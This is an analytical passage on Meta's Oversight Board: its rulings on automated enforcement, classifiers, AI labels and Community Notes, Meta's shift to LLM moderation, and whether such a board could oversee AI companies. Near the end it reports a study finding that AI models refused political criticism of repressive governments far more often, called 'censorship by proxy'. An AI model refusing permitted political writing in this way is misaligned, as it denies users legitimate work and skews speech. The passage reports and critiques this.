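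Meta welcomed the rulings that left up or restored posts but did not mention the removals in its statement to Reuters. Platformer criticised the Board from the other side, writing in a headline on its *oversight board* page that the Board had given Meta "a pass on anti-trans posts" and suggesting that its independence might be waning. Upholding Meta's decisions is weak evidence of waning independence, since an independent panel will sometimes agree with the company. The Board's public rebuke of Meta is better evidence that it is free to criticise the company, but the rebuke came three months after Meta changed the rules.

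The Board also made 17 recommendations. It asked Meta to enforce its bullying rules better, specify which hateful ideologies it bans, and assess whether the changes would do more harm in countries at war or in crisis. Turner's summary of Meta's responses through the end of 2025 counts all the Board's recommendations together, so it does not show how many of these 17 Meta accepted or carried out.

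In one recommendation, the Board asked Meta to assess Community Notes, the system of user-written context that replaced fact-checking in the United States, and to publish the results every six months. Meta had introduced this policy without consulting the Board, but later in 2025 it asked the Board how to expand the system abroad. In an opinion published in 2026, the Board warned that the notes could contribute to harm in repressive states, conflicts and high-risk elections.

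That September, Meta announced tests in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board (2026) credited the company with following its advice to test carefully before a wider launch. But the board had not received the first report it had requested on how Meta would assess the risks in each country. It also repeated a request, first made 17 months earlier, for data on how the notes were working in the United States, and urged Meta not to treat them as a direct replacement for fact-checking.

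## Can the Board reach Meta's algorithms and automated enforcement?

Meta's software does two separate jobs that critics often call "the algorithm". Ranking chooses which posts each user sees and in what order, and it can spread a false story that breaks no rule to millions of people. Automated enforcement removes, labels or restricts posts without a person deciding each case. It relies heavily on classifiers, machine-learning models that estimate whether a post breaks a rule, and it can remove a harmless post before anyone sees it.

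The Board has far more power over enforcement than over ranking. It can order Meta to restore a post, whether a person or a classifier removed it, and it can recommend changes to the software. But users cannot appeal to the Board about how few people Meta showed their post to, and the Board can only ask questions and give advice about ranking.

Meta sometimes leaves a post up, or restores it after an appeal, but makes it harder to find. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) returns to the video of a kidnapping on 7 October 2023, which Meta had restored behind a warning screen. The screen hid the video from people under 18, and Meta stopped recommending it to other Facebook users. The Board objected that such limits may be unjustified for posts that draw attention to human rights abuses, and that Meta imposes them without explanation.

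### The systems critique

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) argued that most people who write about moderation wrongly model it on the courts. They picture a company writing rules as a legislature would, and moderators applying them to one post after another as judges would. Douek called this "misleading and incomplete" because it leads regulators to think that more rights of appeal will make platforms accountable, when the most important decisions are made earlier, as a company designs the system. The Berkman Klein Center (2022) quoted Douek's alternative description of moderation as "mass speech administration". A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, concluded that moderation should draw on administrative law, which governs public agencies, rather than on how courts hear cases.

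After the attack of 7 October, for example, Meta lowered the confidence its classifiers needed before they removed posts from Israel and Gaza as graphic, hateful, violent or bullying, so they removed posts that were only slightly likely to break a rule. One was a video about a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital. Software also rejected the user's appeal, so no person looked at the video at either stage. The Board overturned the removal, but a ruling on one video could not undo Meta's change, which had affected posts in every language from the whole area.

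Kate Klonick, another scholar of online speech, responded to Douek in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*. Klonick liked much about treating moderation as a complex, changing system, but objected to presenting this as a new and superior way of understanding it. Their disagreement is mostly about earlier scholarship and does not refute Douek's criticism of the Board. The Board is the most court-like part of Meta's moderation, and it can answer Douek only if its cases reveal faults in the system and lead Meta to fix them.

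Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Center on AI Governance, doubts that the Board has the capacity or regional reach to do this. *Meta's Oversight Board races to govern the AI surge*, Bhattacharya's report for the news site Rest of World, quotes her as saying that AI has caused an explosion in the "volume, velocity, and cross-language nature" of the problems the Board is supposed to watch. She thinks the Board needs either more members or more research staff, regional advisers and faster emergency procedures.

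Owono partly answers the criticism about regional reach. On Ctrl-Alt-Speech, she said that her colleagues in Australia, Taiwan, Ghana, South Africa and Europe have knowledge that helps the Board find problems Meta has missed. But twenty-one people cannot cover most of the languages on Meta's platforms, and Adams's point about capacity has become harder to dismiss as the staff has shrunk.

### The question Facebook would not answer

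The Board had its clearest chance to ask about ranking in 2021, when it reviewed Facebook's decision to suspend Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol. In AFP's *Facebook panel member on Trump ban ruling* (2021), Owono said the company had been right to act but that an indefinite suspension was "completely arbitrary". The ruling gave Facebook six months to reassess the penalty.

Before ruling, the Board sent Facebook 46 questions, as Owono remembered it. She told the Technology Policy Institute in 2022 that one was whether the company's algorithms had helped spread the story that the election was fraudulent. Researchers had claimed that the algorithms favoured posts likely to provoke a reaction. Facebook declined to answer the question about them.

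Owono said this was "not a failure". She considered it a victory that the Board could have the exchange in public and that the company had to respond, even if the response was no. She hoped it had led other organisations to press Facebook harder on the same point.

This argument has some merit. Owono's own campaigning group had often received no reply at all from platforms, and a refusal in such a prominent case gives researchers and legislators something definite to ask about. But she named no organisation that later got an answer. The refusal also didn't reveal whether Facebook had damaging evidence, had never studied the question or thought it irrelevant to the suspension. The Board failed to find out what ranking had done and had to decide the case without knowing, and Facebook faced no penalty.

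Owono also said that the Board would not comment without a case or a request from Meta. It has since become more willing to speak up. *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, the Board's essay about fabricated footage of war, says such material is sustained in part by technology companies' "own engagement-driven business model". In September 2026 the Board recommended that Meta do more to limit the spread of deceptive AI posts. The Board can therefore criticise ranking and propose changes to it, which is more than some of its early critics expected, but Meta may refuse to make them.

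### Owono's concession

Later in the same interview, the host asked whether Facebook's pursuit of clicks was itself the problem. Owono replied that reacting to one post after another was "exhausting" and, speaking for herself, that she didn't think it was sustainable. She wanted to ask whether a company had safeguards to stop its business model, whatever it was, from harming speech and safety. "We don't have that as of now," she said.

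She compared this to cybersecurity, where a company may need a licence and has to follow compliance rules before it can sell a product. A new social network should likewise be designed with safety features. Users should also find out each year how often a platform enforced each rule, and whether people or software did it.

The host asked whether she was criticising the Board's own method. Owono replied that the Board was using its cases to supply the clear principles that moderators often lacked. Like Douek, Owono thinks the important choices come before anyone reviews a post, but she believes a body that reviews posts can influence those choices. The evidence for her view comes from cases in which one mistake led the Board to discover a fault in Meta's software.

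### What single cases have changed

In the Colombian case, a reviewer at Meta wrongly added the cartoon, which showed police violence, to a media-matching bank, a store of images and videos already judged to break the rules. Meta's software compares new uploads with the bank and removes any match, so one person's mistake led it to delete the cartoon wherever it appeared. The Board found that 215 users had appealed and 98% had won. Meta kept restoring individual copies while its software kept removing others. Meta took the cartoon out of the bank only when the case reached the Board in 2022.

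The Board told Meta to reassess material in the banks when users win a high proportion of appeals against its removal. According to the Oversight Board's five-year report, Meta set up a team to manage the banks better and introduced "spike" detection, which alerts the company when a bank is catching many posts that break no rule. This is a good answer to Douek because the repair applies to every image in the banks. However, neither Meta nor the Board has published how many wrong entries the new detection has caught, so we don't know how much it has fixed.

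One of the Board's first cases concerned a pink Instagram picture that a user in Brazil had posted to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. A classifier trained to find nudity removed the picture, even though Meta's rules allowed such nudity for medical purposes and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top.

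The Board advised Meta to make its software better at reading text laid over images. Meta introduced a change in July 2021 that sent more of these posts to a human reviewer. The Board has published two figures for the result:

- In its 2024 paper, an extra 2,500 posts went to human review over 30 days in February and March 2023, or about 83 a day.
- In its five-year report, an extra 1,000 posts went to human review over 28 days in 2023, or about 36 a day.

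The two figures may cover different periods, but the Board does not explain why they differ. Both also count posts that Meta sent to a reviewer instead of removing automatically, and some of those may have come down later. The effect is useful to people looking for medical information, but it is small on platforms that carry billions of posts a day.

A Russian case had a much wider effect. Meta had removed a comment by a supporter of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny because it called another user a "cowardly bot". The Board recommended telling users when a single word had caused a removal, so they could change it and post again. Meta went further and began warning people before they published anything its software flagged as a possible rule violation. Over twelve weeks in 2023, more than 100 million posts and comments triggered these warnings, 17 million of them under the bullying rules.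 The figures do not show how many users changed their words, or how many of the warnings were mistaken.

### AI labels

The Board uses the cartoon and the breast cancer picture as examples in its publications. Owono's example on Ctrl-Alt-Speech was the labelling of AI-made posts, which she traced to a decision about manipulated media.

That decision, from 2024, concerned a video of President Joe Biden placing an "I voted" sticker on his granddaughter. Someone had edited it without AI, looping the moment his hand touched her chest so that he appeared to be groping her. The Board agreed with Meta that the video could stay up, but argued that rules should address the risk of misleading people, whatever tool someone had used. A label would warn viewers while leaving the post up. Meta then announced that it would label a wider range of altered images, video and audio.

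Owono said Meta's figures for people engaging with the labels were "like millions, probably even billions on Instagram", and that people had clicked on them to learn more. The Board's five-year report gives these figures for 29 days in October 2024:

| Platform | Labelled posts that users viewed | Posts whose label users clicked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 360 million | 6 million | 1.7% |
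| Instagram | 330 million | 13 million | 3.9% |

The published figures support "millions" of clicks but not "billions". They count posts with clicked labels, not total clicks, so the number of clicks must be at least as high, but reaching one billion would take an average of 77 clicks on each of the 13 million Instagram posts. Owono may have been thinking of another line in the same report, about labels on billions of pieces of manipulated content. Her wider claim is sound, since the Board recommended labels and Meta introduced them on a very large scale. Most of the labelled posts drew no clicks, though people can read a label without clicking it.

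The Board has become less satisfied with the labels. In *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, a March 2026 decision, it overruled Meta's choice to leave up a post without a "High Risk AI" label, a stronger warning than the ordinary "AI info" label. It told Meta to use such warnings much more often and to write a separate rule for AI-generated posts.

A case six months later concerned a fake video in which a Scottish councillor appeared to excuse rape by refugees. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the councillor and another user reported the video and then appealed, but no person at Meta reviewed it at either stage. When the Board raised the case, Meta decided that the video did not even need an AI label. The Board ordered Meta to remove it as hate speech. Most members thought that, without the hate speech, it should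 have carried a "High Risk AI" label. One minority would have removed it as misinformation, partly because Meta applies few AI labels in practice. Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, reported that the Board also wanted Meta to prioritize AI content that users report.

### Coded hatred and less-resourced languages

Automated enforcement also misses posts it should catch. The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) concerns two posts from May 2025 that used monkey emojis to refer to Black people. One was a Brazilian video about football clubs competing for young players, and the other was a comment under a video in which an Instagram user in Ireland condemned racism.

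Meta's classifiers flagged both posts as possible hate speech but took no action. They classified the Brazilian post as breaking no rule and could not confidently identify the Irish comment as English. Twelve people reported the Brazilian post and 62 reported the Irish comment, but Meta did not prioritize either set of reports for human review. When users appealed, human reviewers left both posts up. A routing fault had also sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who could not read Portuguese. Meta removed both posts only after the Board chose the cases.

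The Board learned more about the system from these two posts than from its 2021 question about ranking. Meta answered all of the Board's questions. It said that since January 2025 it has generally removed hateful posts only after users or partner organisations report them, except in some crises and other special situations. It had also begun using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to recheck posts that other software had marked for removal. This can keep harmless posts from being removed, but it would not have affected these two posts, because the other software had not marked them.

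The Board asked Meta to audit the examples it uses to train its classifiers and to share the detailed results. Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025), updated in April 2026, marks this recommendation as "Implementing in Full". But Meta says it already updates the training data, generally every day, and promises only to consider sharing some insights with the Board in confidence, which is less than the Board asked for. Meta also plans to train classifiers partly on decisions made by its more advanced AI, so mistakes by that AI could spread to the classifiers.

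Owono argues that moderation fails some groups much more often than others. In the Oversight Board's 2026 question-and-answer piece, she names speakers of lower-resource languages (those with little text for training software), people in conflict zones, and journalists and activists who face harassment. The Board's record supports her. The Board recommended an outside review of how Facebook had treated posts about Israel and Palestine. The review Meta then commissioned linked much of the bias against Palestinian users to a lack of language resources and poor guidance for moderators. Limited language skills had also contributed to Meta leaving up antisemitic posts. In 2022 the company said it had introduced a Hebrew classifier. The Irish comment shows that the software can fail in English too.

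Owono said in 2022 that people in many countries hardly use the report button, because someone who expects nothing from reporting a crime to the police will expect nothing from Facebook either. Meta now relies on reports to remove most hateful posts, so places where people seldom report will get less protection, even if the classifier works equally well in every language.

### Meta's move from reviewers to AI

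Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely less on human moderators from outside companies and more on AI built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said the new systems must first "consistently perform better than our current methods", as quoted by Social Media Today. In MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation*, the company said people would still oversee "the most complex, high-impact decisions", such as appeals over disabled accounts.

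*Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, a heise online article, cited a Financial Times report that language models had replaced half of all requests for human review, and that Meta expected them to handle nine in ten for some kinds of content by the end of 2026. The newspaper's sources said Meta mainly wanted to help pay for its AI investments, which Meta denied.

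The new systems may well be better. According to daily.dev's summary of Meta's early tests, they found twice as much sexual solicitation as human teams and cut error rates by more than 60%. The summary does not give the languages tested or the starting error rate. For posts like the emoji comments, an average improvement matters less than whether the system can interpret Irish slang or references to Brazilian football.

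Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of posts and other items that users produced in a quarter. Since 0.1% of 200 billion items would be 200 million, even a much lower rate could mean tens of millions of mistakes every quarter. The rate also does not show how often a removal is wrong, because it is a share of everything posted rather than of what Meta removed. In late 2025 a software bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals, a fault that individual appeals could not keep up with.

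The Board has had some early, confidential access to the new system, which Meta is still introducing, according to the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board hopes the models will remove fewer posts by mistake, explain decisions better and work better in less-resourced languages, but warns that they can be biased, invent facts and misread sarcasm or coded language. It has called for independent oversight of the change and asked the public in October how companies should test and audit such systems.

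This is the kind of early involvement Owono wanted in 2022, and it partly meets Douek's criticism. But outsiders can't check what the Board saw, and the Board can't order Meta to delay or change the system. The Board concedes in its five-year report that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". Meta has not fully carried out the Board's request to explain how certain a classifier must be before it removes a post.

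### A model for AI companies

Owono thinks that AI companies need independent oversight too. On Ctrl-Alt-Speech she mentioned news of suicides, especially among young people, and said that talk of innovation was crowding out discussion of the risks. In her view, a body with no stake in the business could bring a human rights framework into product design and help a company deal with problems years before its competitors. She wanted the Board to talk to people who advise and invest in AI startups. Carozza compared worries about chatbots to those about social media when the Board began.

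Her case for outside scrutiny is strong, as it was for Facebook, because a company should not be the only judge of its own mistakes. The Board is a less obvious choice. It gets its money from Meta, which develops AI models and competes with the companies the Board might oversee. Its binding power also applies to posts, which Meta can restore or remove, and there is no post to rule on when a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice in a private conversation.

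The Board's July 2026 study of AI models shows how much an outside body can learn without a company's help. According to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026), the models refused to write political criticism of repressive governments more than twice as often as they refused to write it about more democratic ones. The Board called this "censorship by proxy". Anyone with access to the models can run such a test, but the Board would need the companies' internal records to find out whether the refusals came from the training data, a deliberate rule or an attempt to obey local law.

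Facebook withheld that kind of information in the Trump case. An AI company could copy the Board's structure, appoint excellent members and still refuse to tell them how its model works. To avoid this, the company would have to give the new body a right to inspect training records and safety tests before it releases a product, and accept some consequence if it refuses access.
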